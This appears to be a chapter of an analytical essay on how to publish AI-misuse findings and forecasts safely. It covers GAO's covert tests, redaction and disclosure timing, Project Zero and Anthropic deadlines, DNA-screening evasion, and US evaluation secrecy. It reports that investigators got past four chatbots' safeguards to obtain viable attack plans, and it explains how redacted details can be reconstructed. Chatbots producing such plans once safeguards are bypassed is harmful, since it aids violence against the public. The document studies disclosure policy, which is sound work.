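In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, released *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, a red-team summary that combined several of these methods. Investigators posed as ordinary users of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most-used platforms, and randomly assigned two to a scenario about a homemade bomb and two to one about the electrical grid. Each platform's safeguards intervened, for example by refusing a request or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. All four platforms produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, visits and interviews with experts, and judged them viable.

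GAO named the four platforms and published the two scenarios, the time taken and the fact that the safeguards had failed. It redacted specific results and information about the models to prevent misuse, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). It printed a redacted re-creation of a timeline, a modified image and a simulated map in place of what the platforms had produced. But its main table gave the general kind of place each platform had suggested attacking. Congress hardly needed that detail to see that the safeguards had failed, and news organisations repeated it.

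GAO randomly labeled the platforms A to D in its results. This was part of the same effort to keep information about the models from people who might misuse it, since an attacker could have used a table with names to choose a platform for each kind of attack. The letters also prevent unfair comparisons. GAO tested each platform only once, so one might have looked worse than the others by chance or because it had the easier scenario.

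However, the letters protect less than they seem to. GAO got past the safeguards of all four platforms, so an attacker could pick any of them and find one that had failed. A careful reader could also have matched a company to its letter if the company had disputed a detail that appeared under only that letter, because GAO printed the companies' replies under their own names.

*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) describes mostly mild replies to GAO's findings. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models and that it was still improving them. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond and acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but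 it said it could not verify GAO's findings. ABC News reported that GAO had shared its findings with companies that asked for them. If Anthropic, which made one of the four platforms, could not check the results, the public cannot either.

Attackers probably learned almost nothing from seeing the two types of attack named, because terrorists have used bombs for well over a century and power grids are an obvious target. According to GAO, the new development was that the platforms could turn existing information into viable plans within hours, when the same work might otherwise take weeks or months.

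That is useful to someone planning an attack, as is the news that common techniques can get past the safeguards and that experts thought the results would work. A would-be bomber can't normally have a bomb squad commander review a plan, as GAO did. The report was therefore an attention hazard more because it pointed to the tool than because it pointed to the crime. Its effect was probably still small, because some attackers had already thought of using AI. Authorities in Florida and Canada say that gunmen there used it to plan mass shootings. Investigators also found mistakes in the plans, including roads in the wrong place, which might make readers trust chatbots less.

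In the report's favor, Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the study, promised hearings in January 2027, when she was due to become chair of the Senate's homeland security committee. A less detailed report would probably have had the same effect. The finding that all four platforms produced attack plans that experts judged viable is alarming enough without saying what the plans were for.

### Probabilities without routes

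A forecast can also leave out the misuse routes altogether. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records about the danger of AI-enabled epidemics. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and estimated that it would rise to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. With safeguards on those models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimated risk would fall to 0.4%.

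These headline numbers don't identify a pathogen or a method, so a terrorist learns little from them beyond the experts' view that AI would help. A terrorist could also learn something about defences from the drop from 1.5% to 0.4%, which implies that much of the danger would involve poorly protected models or unscreened DNA orders. But people who wanted compulsory screening had often made this argument already. A government can use the estimate to decide whether to pay for screening, while a hospital or university laboratory can do much less with it.

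As with the milk paper, years without such an epidemic would hardly test the main estimates, because a decade without one is likely whether the yearly risk is 0.3% (about a 97% chance) or 1.5% (about 86%). The forecast about AI's abilities was much easier to check. The median expert did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030, but testing showed that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. An author who has to leave out the routes can therefore still include an intermediate prediction that readers can check.

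### One forecast at four levels of detail

Imagine a researcher who has tested the telephone lines of three banks with a cloned voice, with the banks' permission, making 40 calls to each. Northgate Bank accepted the voice 14 times and the other two accepted it twice each. (The banks and the numbers are invented.) The researcher could publish any of these:

1. **Full:** "Northgate Bank accepted a cloned voice in 14 of 40 calls, and it does not ask for a second proof of identity for payments under £500. There is a 70% chance that criminals will defraud its customers this way by the end of next year."
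2. **Without the name:** "One of the three banks we tested accepted a cloned voice in 14 of 40 calls, and it does not ask for a second proof of identity for small payments. There is a 70% chance that criminals will defraud its customers this way by the end of next year."
3. **Aggregated:** "Between 10% and 20% of our calls succeeded. Banks that accept a voice as proof of identity should ring customers back before making a payment. There is a 70% chance that the police will record at least 100 such frauds next year."
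4. **Vague:** "Fraud using cloned voices is a growing concern for the financial sector."

The full version gives defenders every detail. Northgate's customers can complain or leave, and its managers will find it hard to delay the repair. But a fraudster also learns which bank to call and how much to ask for.

Removing the name takes away most of that pressure, because customers don't know whether to worry. It may delay a fraudster by only an afternoon. Someone who guessed which three banks were in the study could call each one five times. At Northgate's failure rate, five calls have an 88% chance of getting through at least once, so the caller would probably find a way in, though the bank might notice the calls.

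The aggregated version omits the target bank and the payment limit, but fraudsters still learn from it that the method sometimes works. Other banks get a clear instruction, and anyone can check the prediction against police figures. The main drawback is that Northgate, which failed 35% of the time, may read "between 10% and 20%" and assume it is about average. The two safer banks may also spend money they could have used elsewhere.

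A vague forecast doesn't help fraudsters, but it also gives banks no reason to act. It can't be wrong, because it contains no date, number or event.

The best choice here is to publish the aggregated version and send Northgate the full one privately. The other banks can add a call-back check without knowing Northgate's name, and there is no need to publicize Northgate's payment limit unless it refuses to act.

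### How partial disclosure fails

Readers can sometimes work out details that a report omits. Suppose the researcher's full report gives the total, 18 successful calls out of 120. The two safer banks have good reason to publicize their results, so one mentions in a press release that a cloned voice fooled it only twice in 40 calls, and a manager at the other says the same at a conference. Anyone can now subtract 4 from 18 and see that the third bank, Northgate, failed 14 times, even though neither the researcher nor the other banks published anything about Northgate.

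The MLCommons figures show how easily readers can work out an unpublished result from published averages. Unsafe answers rose by an average of 7.57 percentage points across all eight models and about 21 points across the three smallest, so the average change for the other five was close to zero. MLCommons also published the overall result for each model, but an author who wanted to hide how the larger models did would have revealed their average by publishing the other two.

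The colleague who checks whether the draft's facts are already public can also try to reconstruct the omitted details from the draft, earlier editions, slides, interviews and anything the tested organisations are likely to say about themselves. The author also has to consider what is already public when updating a forecast. If last year's total covered tests at three banks and this year's covers the same tests but leaves out one bank, readers can subtract one total from the other to find that bank's result.

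A category can be so narrow that it identifies a single organisation. "A large bank" might describe a dozen companies, but "a large bank with its headquarters in Cardiff that uses voice checks" might describe one. Statistical agencies have long had this problem with census tables, and they often withhold very small counts. An author can similarly count how many organisations or systems fit each description and merge categories until each contains at least, say, ten. When only four AI platforms are relevant, as in GAO's tests, merging can't produce a large group, so it is safer to assume that readers will work out the names.

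Visible redactions show readers where to look. If the author blacks out the figure in "does not ask for a second proof of identity for payments under £500", a fraudster still learns that there is a limit and can find it by trying a few amounts. Rewriting the sentence as "does not check every payment carefully enough" reveals less. If the redacted text is a chatbot's answer, a reader might also be able to get a similar answer from the same chatbot. GAO's redactions therefore protect mainly against people who are unwilling or unable to repeat its tests, or who try after the companies have improved their safeguards.

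Removing passages without telling anyone would attract less attention, but it would mislead defenders, who might think the document is complete. The author can state at the beginning that every entry, sensitive or not, omits the same kinds of detail. An independent reviewer who has seen the original can add whether the omissions affect the conclusions, as Charnock and colleagues propose.

Cautious authors are most likely to fail by being too vague, because nobody blames them for it. They can test for this by showing the public version to someone who would have to act on it, such as the head of security at a bank that was not in the study, and asking what that person would do in response. If the answer is "nothing", the authors should add back the details that person needs to act, starting with who ought to act and what they should do, since these usually help an attacker least.

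## Choosing when to publish

A researcher who has privately told Northgate Bank about its weak voice check still has to decide how long to wait before publishing. Waiting gives the bank time to add a call-back check while few fraudsters know about the weakness, but this helps only if the bank uses the time.

Delaying publication also fails if fraudsters find the weakness themselves, if the news leaks, or if nobody could fix the weakness quietly. A bank can change its procedures in secret, but teaching people to distrust a familiar voice requires a public warning.

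Private warnings also leave people out. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers early access to Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. At first, these partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would let them share their findings with regulators, open-source developers and the public. Lawmakers in Washington worried that restrictions on disclosure could hold back other defenders, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

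### Comparing delay with immediate publication

Suppose that publishing immediately would leave two months in which attackers know of a weakness and defences are not ready. If the author warns the defenders privately instead, they take six months, because nobody outside is pressing them. (These numbers are invented.) In each month of secrecy, attackers who don't yet know have a chance *p* of discovering the weakness, and they can use it from the following month. The expected number of exposed months is the sum of the chances that they know by the end of months one to five:

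[1 − (1 − *p*)] + [1 − (1 − *p*)²] + [1 − (1 − *p*)³] + [1 − (1 − *p*)⁴] + [1 − (1 − *p*)⁵]

At 10% a month, the five terms are 0.1, 0.19, 0.271, 0.344 and 0.41, which add up to about 1.3.

| Attackers' monthly chance of discovery | Exposed months with private notice | Exposed months with immediate publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2 |
| 30% | 3.1 | 2 |

Private notice is better as long as the monthly chance is below about 17%, or about 89% a year. The 2017 estimates for software flaws, about 6% to 20% a year, are less than 2% a month. AI has raised the rate since then by an unknown amount, but it would have to be many times the 2017 estimates before immediate publication was better in this example.

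Leaks have the same effect as discovery. If attackers have a 10% monthly chance of finding the weakness themselves and a separate 5% monthly chance of learning of it through a leak, the expected exposure rises to 1.8 months and delay is barely worthwhile. If the monthly chance of a leak is 10%, the expected exposure rises to 2.2 months and delay does more harm than good.

The sum counts all exposed months equally, which understates the case for delay, because publication can inform every attacker at once, whereas an independent discovery may inform only one gang. But defenders who don't know that the gang has found the weakness have no reason to watch for attacks that use it.

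If nobody can prepare in secret, waiting postpones the two dangerous months after publication without shortening them, and attackers may find the route during the delay. If the chance of that is 10% a month, the expected time exposed rises from 2 months to about 3.3.

The six months defenders need is often the easiest number to change. If a deadline made them finish in three months, even a 30% monthly chance of discovery would mean only 0.8 months of exposure on average.

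### Why software researchers set deadlines

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. For over a decade, its researchers had let software makers choose when to publish the flaws they reported. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team therefore began giving companies 90 days, after which it would publish the details whether or not there was a fix.

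Between February 2015 and July 2025, the team counted 1,927 flaws that had been either fixed or published unfixed. Companies fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day extension, which the team allowed when a patch was nearly ready. The team published the other 60 without a patch. One company responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled how often it released security updates. There was no comparison group, so some of this improvement might have happened anyway, but companies would probably have hurried less without a deadline.

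The team made very few exceptions. The longest was 216 days, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. The team also generally refused to warn other affected organisations early, because it had seen such arrangements increase leaks and slow patches.

Project Zero argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helps attackers. It reasoned that a report usually covers only one of several flaws that an attack needs, and that anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably build a similar attack without the report. That argument is weaker now that AI agents can supply some of the missing skill. It is weaker still in the example of the bank, Northgate, because the bank's weakness is enough for a fraud by itself.

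### Announcing a flaw without describing it

On 29 July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announced each flaw within about a week of reporting it. Each announcement named the company, the product, the report date and the deadline, but gave no technical details. The team still published the details at the end of the usual period.

Willis (2025), who announced the trial, explained that a patch often passes through several companies. After a chip maker patches its software, owners of phones that contain the chip are not safe until the phone maker sends them the patch. If the patch is announced early, the phone maker knows to expect it and ask for it.

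Willis said this would not help attackers, because the team would release nothing it thought would materially help someone find the flaw, and everyone already knows that complicated software has flaws. But he expected more public attention to unfixed flaws, including some unwelcome attention for companies that supply patches directly to their customers.

This is convincing for a single announcement about a product as large as Windows, but less so for a small program or for the whole list. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 open reports still within their deadlines, 30 of them about one company's image-handling software. An attacker with an AI model could reasonably take that as a sign of where to search. The list has no data on attacks, so it can't show whether anyone did.

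The results for defenders are also unclear. By that date, Project Zero had closed 57 reports from 2026, and only three had taken more than 90 days, compared with about a third of the 37 fixes in its *Reporting Transparency 2025*. But another six reports from 2026 were overdue and still unfixed, five of them about Google's own Android or Pixel products, and the mix of products had changed between the two years. The trial was meant to get patches onto people's devices sooner, but for 46 of the 57 closed reports, the team listed the date when the first device received protection as "Unknown".

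### Shorter deadlines in 2026

In November 2026 both Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines, within three days of each other.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days to fix a flaw, then up to 30 more for people to install the patch | 90 days from the report in all cases, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for others |

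In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) explained Project Zero's reasoning that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, so secrecy protects users for less time. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) makes the same argument and reports that rediscovery is increasing, though it gives no rate. It adds that AI can help write the patches.

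Software companies had told Project Zero that cutting its disclosure deadline immediately would expose users while the companies were still learning to work faster. They also warned that staff might fix a minor flaw with a deadline before a serious flaw without one, and that companies facing an impossible deadline might stop trying to meet it. Project Zero reduced its deadline in stages partly because of these objections.

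These objections are serious. Of the 57 reports from 2026 that Project Zero had closed, only 19 took 30 days or less. If companies kept working at that speed under the 2028 rule, Project Zero would publish two thirds of those flaws before a patch was ready. The deadline is meant to make companies patch faster, but they also have more to fix. Silvanovich wrote that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software by 2 November 2026, and knew of patches for 629 of them.

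The case for publishing sooner is stronger when attackers are more likely to make the discovery themselves, and weaker when repairs take longer. If overworked defenders in the invented example needed four months after publication instead of two, the break-even chance of discovery would rise from 17% to about 49% a month. The case for a 30-day deadline therefore depends on AI speeding up repairs as well as attacks, and the evidence that it speeds up repairs is so far much weaker.

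The two organisations disagree about whether to withhold the details of a flaw after its patch comes out. Silvanovich thinks that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, and that withholding the details therefore creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic will still wait 30 days, down from 45, to give people time to install the patch. Silvanovich is probably right about attackers who study patches, but Anthropic's wait may slow down those who don't. It also makes defenders who want the details wait for them.

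### The protein-design study

A study of DNA screening shows how private notice can work outside ordinary software. Some companies make DNA to order and use software to check orders for sequences that could produce a toxin or part of a dangerous virus. In autumn 2023, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so the software no longer recognised it. Virtually all the redesigned sequences got through, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

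They had prepared the test for a workshop that October. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, came with the paper and told them they probably did not want to distribute it. They shared it quietly with a few trusted people and worked with DNA companies and software makers on a fix.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Microsoft finds the weakness and warns a few companies and officials |
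| Within one or two weeks | The major screening platforms have a first patch |
| About July 2024 | The team tells an international consortium of DNA companies about the weakness and the repair |
| December 2024 | A preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, makes the work public with many details left out |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the study |

Jacob Beal, who worked on one of the screening programs, asked early on whom the team could safely tell. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was considered close enough to the problem to include. That is a good test of whether the warning would teach someone anything, but not of whether they are trustworthy.

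Between the first patch and the wider warning, the team extended its tests from one toxin to 72 proteins. GlobalSpec reported that the repaired software caught 97% of the sequences that seemed most dangerous. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the sequences, caught or missed, would have been harmful. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a follow-up study, reports a harder test of four of the repaired tools. Two passed without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved.

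*Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague for other scientists to reproduce, according to The Tech. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team did not want malicious readers to reproduce the work. The eventual compromise put more information into the paper and restricted access to the riskiest material. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, said on a Microsoft Research podcast that people who worked on responsible protein design had found the argument more convincing because it came with data.

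The biosecurity charity IBBIS now controls the restricted material, which is in three tiers based on how much it might help someone do harm. Applicants need to belong to a recognised institution, or have a good explanation for why they don't, and give a reason for wanting the data. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it turned them down and lets them reply.

The private warning worked for the companies that heard it first. The rest of the industry waited about nine months, although the major platforms had a patch almost immediately. Much of the later delay had little to do with repairs. Wittmann recalled that the team wrote the paper within a month, expanded it within two, and then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to include and how to release it. Another team could save much of that time by agreeing on publication terms while others work on the repair.

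### Proving later what was known

An author who waits to publish may have trouble proving that a forecast came before the events it predicted. A *cryptographic commitment* solves this. A program calculates a *hash* of the document, which is a short string of letters and numbers, and the author publishes only the hash at first. Changing a single comma would produce a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the document. When the author finally publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

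The document must not be easy to guess. If it contained only the sentence "Northgate Bank failed our test", a fraudster could hash that sentence with each bank's name in turn and see which hash matched. Adding a long random number to the document prevents this, provided the author keeps the number secret until publication.

Anthropic used commitments when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so Carlini, Cheng and colleagues left the details out of *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) and acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published hashes for various flaws and exploits they had, and promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

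By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger contained 7,349 commitments. Until Anthropic reports a flaw to the program's maintainers, the ledger shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has sent the report, and the program's name when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn commitments are marked but stay on the list. If entries could be removed, a forecaster could publish hashes of ten contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true.

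The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash was first listed, so an outsider's saved copy is better evidence of timing. Publishing a hash also doesn't force anyone to release the document. VulnCheck complained in June that ten findings were still unpublished after Anthropic's 90-day deadline. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave the maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, pointed out that these flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long.

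A commitment does not help defenders in the meantime. Northgate can't learn from a hash that it needs a call-back check, so the researcher still has to send the bank the report.

### Release triggers

Before sending a private warning, an author can decide what will trigger publication. The usual triggers are a set date, a fix, or evidence that attackers already know the route.

A date is the simplest condition for publication, and it gives the people who receive the warning a reason to act. A fix is harder to define. Project Zero often exchanged several messages with a company about whether a flaw was fixed, and in November it stopped making publication depend on the answer. The researcher could avoid such arguments by agreeing with Northgate on a test, such as 20 calls in which the bank must ring the customer back every time.

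Evidence that attackers already know about a misuse route should shorten the delay before publication, because secrecy then mainly keeps the information from potential victims. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of seven days when attackers are using a flaw, with up to seven more if the maintainer is working on a fix and asks for time. Project Zero also uses a seven-day deadline in such cases. The forecast's author has to say in advance what evidence would count. A confirmed fraud is better evidence than a boast on a criminal forum, which may be false. But the fraud may be the work of the only gang that knows the method, so it justifies publishing a warning sooner but not necessarily the method.

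The researcher can release a different version at each trigger. They might publish the aggregated forecast on 1 June, or within seven days of a confirmed fraud if that comes first. The full report could follow once Northgate passes the test, or on 1 September if Northgate has refused to act. Some details may need no release date. IBBIS will go on reviewing requests for the protein data indefinitely, which is reasonable because scientists who need the data can ask for it, and nobody could take it back once it was public.

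## Deciding who may withhold findings

The people who decide what to withhold often have a stake in the decision. The researcher who tested Northgate Bank gains nothing by hiding its weak voice check. But if Northgate had paid for the tests, it could ask the researcher to remove the £500 limit because fraudsters would use it. It could then give the same reason for removing the failure rate, although this would mainly stop customers leaving. Its managers might sincerely believe both requests were about fraud.

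### Why outsiders can't judge a redaction

People can normally learn something from a company's silence. Suppose ten banks have tested their voice checks and are free to publish the results. The best bank publishes to attract customers. The second best then publishes so that nobody assumes it is one of the worst, and so on until only the worst bank is silent. Economists call this *unravelling*. It stops when banks have a respectable safety reason for silence, because a bank with a terrible result can then say nothing and seem cautious.

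Outsiders can't easily check whether a withheld finding was dangerous. They would have to see it, and the people who have seen it usually can't discuss it.

An American court case shows that people can dispute for decades whether secrecy was justified. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force cited national security and refused to hand over its accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described an engine fire and poor maintenance but revealed very little about the secret equipment. An appeals court still declined to call the original claim fraudulent, because details of the bomber itself could have been sensitive at the time.

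### The American halt on published evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced AI models for the US government. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) attributes the news to a *Wall Street Journal* story based on several unnamed people. *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), from the anonymous news tracker The Standing, adds that the officials involved included the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and that the halt would last until the government had carried out a new executive order.

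President Trump had signed that order, number 14409, on 2 June. It directs the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" and when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Developers can choose whether to take part. Those that do give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before its first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

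The order's stated reason is "national security considerations that require coordinated action across executive departments and agencies", as quoted by Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) of the law firm King & Spalding. This explains why several agencies are involved, but not what harm publishing an evaluation would do. There are decent reasons to keep the tests secret, since developers could train on them and detailed results might attract thieves. But the classified process covers hacking, while the reported halt applied to the capabilities of leading models generally.

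In a letter on 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published" (Budd, 2026), although he agreed that the NSA should help deal with the security risks. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and pointed out that CAISI had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. He did not say who should decide how much publication was possible.

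### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the rules for its voluntary testing scheme around 1 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it had no plans to publish them and that only companies that might take part would see them. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) gives two defences of the secrecy, which are national security and that the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the outlet that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

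Chilson's distinction is a good one. A hacker learns almost nothing from a rule about how many days the government may keep a model, but everyone affected by the rule needs to know it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that, two months later, outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with other governments.

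Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued them on 1 September, according to its account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Two weeks later it had received 132 pages from the White House science office. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that nearly everything of interest was blacked out.

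The group then narrowed its request, and on 30 October Cairncross's office refused all of it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), published in November, describes the government's list of the 30 records it was withholding, which total 60 pages.

| Record | Pages | Main grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, internal deliberations and legal advice |
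| A draft executive order from May, covering the scheme's legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the messages. A list of other firms with early access would have been very useful to the criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies to reach an unreleased version of Claude, but the draft order would be of little use to him. The framework may contain some sensitive passages, such as the level of hacking ability at which a model is covered, but the government said it could not separate out any part of any record for release.

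The law lets a judge read withheld records privately, but as of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds for withholding. Freedom-of-information requests are in any case a slow check, since AI companies can release several new models while one is pending. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple one.

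### What the centre has published since

By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, describes it as having stopped publishing its research. That is too strong. NIST lists five publications since June:

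- an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July
- a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 23 July
- an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August
- advice on handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions, in October
- a draft guide to uplift studies, on 24 November

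The draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

All three assessments are of Chinese models, a pattern that began before the halt. The most recent evaluation on the list clearly devoted to an American model dates from before June 2025, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. The halt therefore did not end a regular series of public reports on American models, though it may have prevented one from starting.

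The published assessments contain the kind of finding an attacker could use. CAISI (2026) reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with writing exploits and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The assessment gives only a group average for the best American models, 28.5 steps.

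Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, and Moonshot planned to do the same with Kimi K3, so nobody can fix every copy. Findings about such models would be among the first to withhold if the only aim were to keep weaknesses from attackers. But publishing them may still do more good than harm, because businesses learn which models to avoid, and CAISI noted that people who run a downloadable model themselves can bypass its safeguards anyway.

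A wish to promote American companies would explain the choice of models at least as well as a wish to frustrate attackers. The choice may also be innocent, because the centre often tests American models before release, using information that the companies supply in confidence, whereas it can download most Chinese ones. Outsiders would need to see the unpublished evaluations to know which explanation is right.

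Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's managers to report to it informally. Some critics feared that the centre would soften its findings to please the industry. Others thought the arrangement could make the centre more prominent and perhaps increase its budget, currently $10 million a year.

One finding about safeguards did reach the public through a partner. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, and the results of about 30 models. The questions have both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that even when models recognised this, they usually answered. Scale kept test data private. Even in chemistry, then, it is possible to publish a worrying general result without the dangerous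 detail. (Scale also has an interest in publicity, since it builds tests for governments.)

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, ends its list of ten practices for AI developers with "Share Information Publicly". It covers systems that misbehave by themselves rather than people who misuse them. The advice is voluntary, but in some places the law requires developers to publish.

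### What developers must publish and may remove

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's text closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

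| | California, closely followed by New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer publishes | Its safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk | Summaries of its safety framework and model reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| What it may remove | Whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Whatever would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
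| What checks the removals | It describes the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, and keeps the original for five years | The EU's AI Office receives much fuller versions |

Both approaches allow secrecy for commercial reasons as well as for safety, so the stated reason matters. If a company says it removed something to protect a trade secret, a reader can ask whether a competitor would benefit from it. California requires companies to explain their redactions, but only as far as the concern behind the redaction permits, so a company could argue that even the explanation would be dangerous. Keeping the unredacted original discourages this a little, because investigators might read it later and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

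In Europe a regulator sees more at the start, but the public gets only a summary and no explanation of each removal. The European approach is better for catching a company that hides a serious danger, provided the AI Office has enough staff to read what it receives. California's rule is more useful to journalists and researchers, and the two would work well together.

None of these texts does much about ordinary fraud. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company whose voice model helped thousands of fraudsters steal £5,000 each would probably not have to report it. The laws also bind only developers, so they would not have required CAISI to publish anything.

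### The biosecurity dispute

People who work on preventing epidemics have argued for years about how much to say in public. Many follow an informal norm against discussing threat models, even in general terms, without a clear reason.

The case for withholding findings rests partly on the lack of a quick remedy. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who moved into biosecurity, compared the two fields in a 2023 essay, *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*. In computing, it is good practice to explain in detail how you found a flaw, so that others can find similar ones. In biology this would be reckless, because nobody can fix a weakness in the human body within 90 days. Defenders may not need the detail either. Better air filters and earlier detection of outbreaks work against many diseases, so a government can fund them without a public list of the worst ones.

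Supporters of the norm also worry about the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose ten researchers independently discover the same dangerous idea, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so the least cautious person usually decides for everyone. Gregory Lewis used this argument in 2018 to criticise scientists who had published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. A shared habit of staying silent, or of asking colleagues first, reduces the problem.

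Megan Crawford, Finan Adamson and Jeffrey Ladish described the costs of the norm in *Bioinfohazards* (2019). Newcomers are told to avoid the subject but not why, because the reasons might be hazardous too. Crawford and colleagues thought that, without an explanation, people might move their discussions to less careful forums, where they could spread dangerous ideas out of ignorance. The toxic-molecule researchers show that such ignorance is possible.

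Secrecy also protects bad arguments, as Alberts warned when he defended the milk paper. If an expert asks for money or new laws because of a danger that only insiders may examine, the expert could be right, but outsiders can't check whether the threat model is sound.

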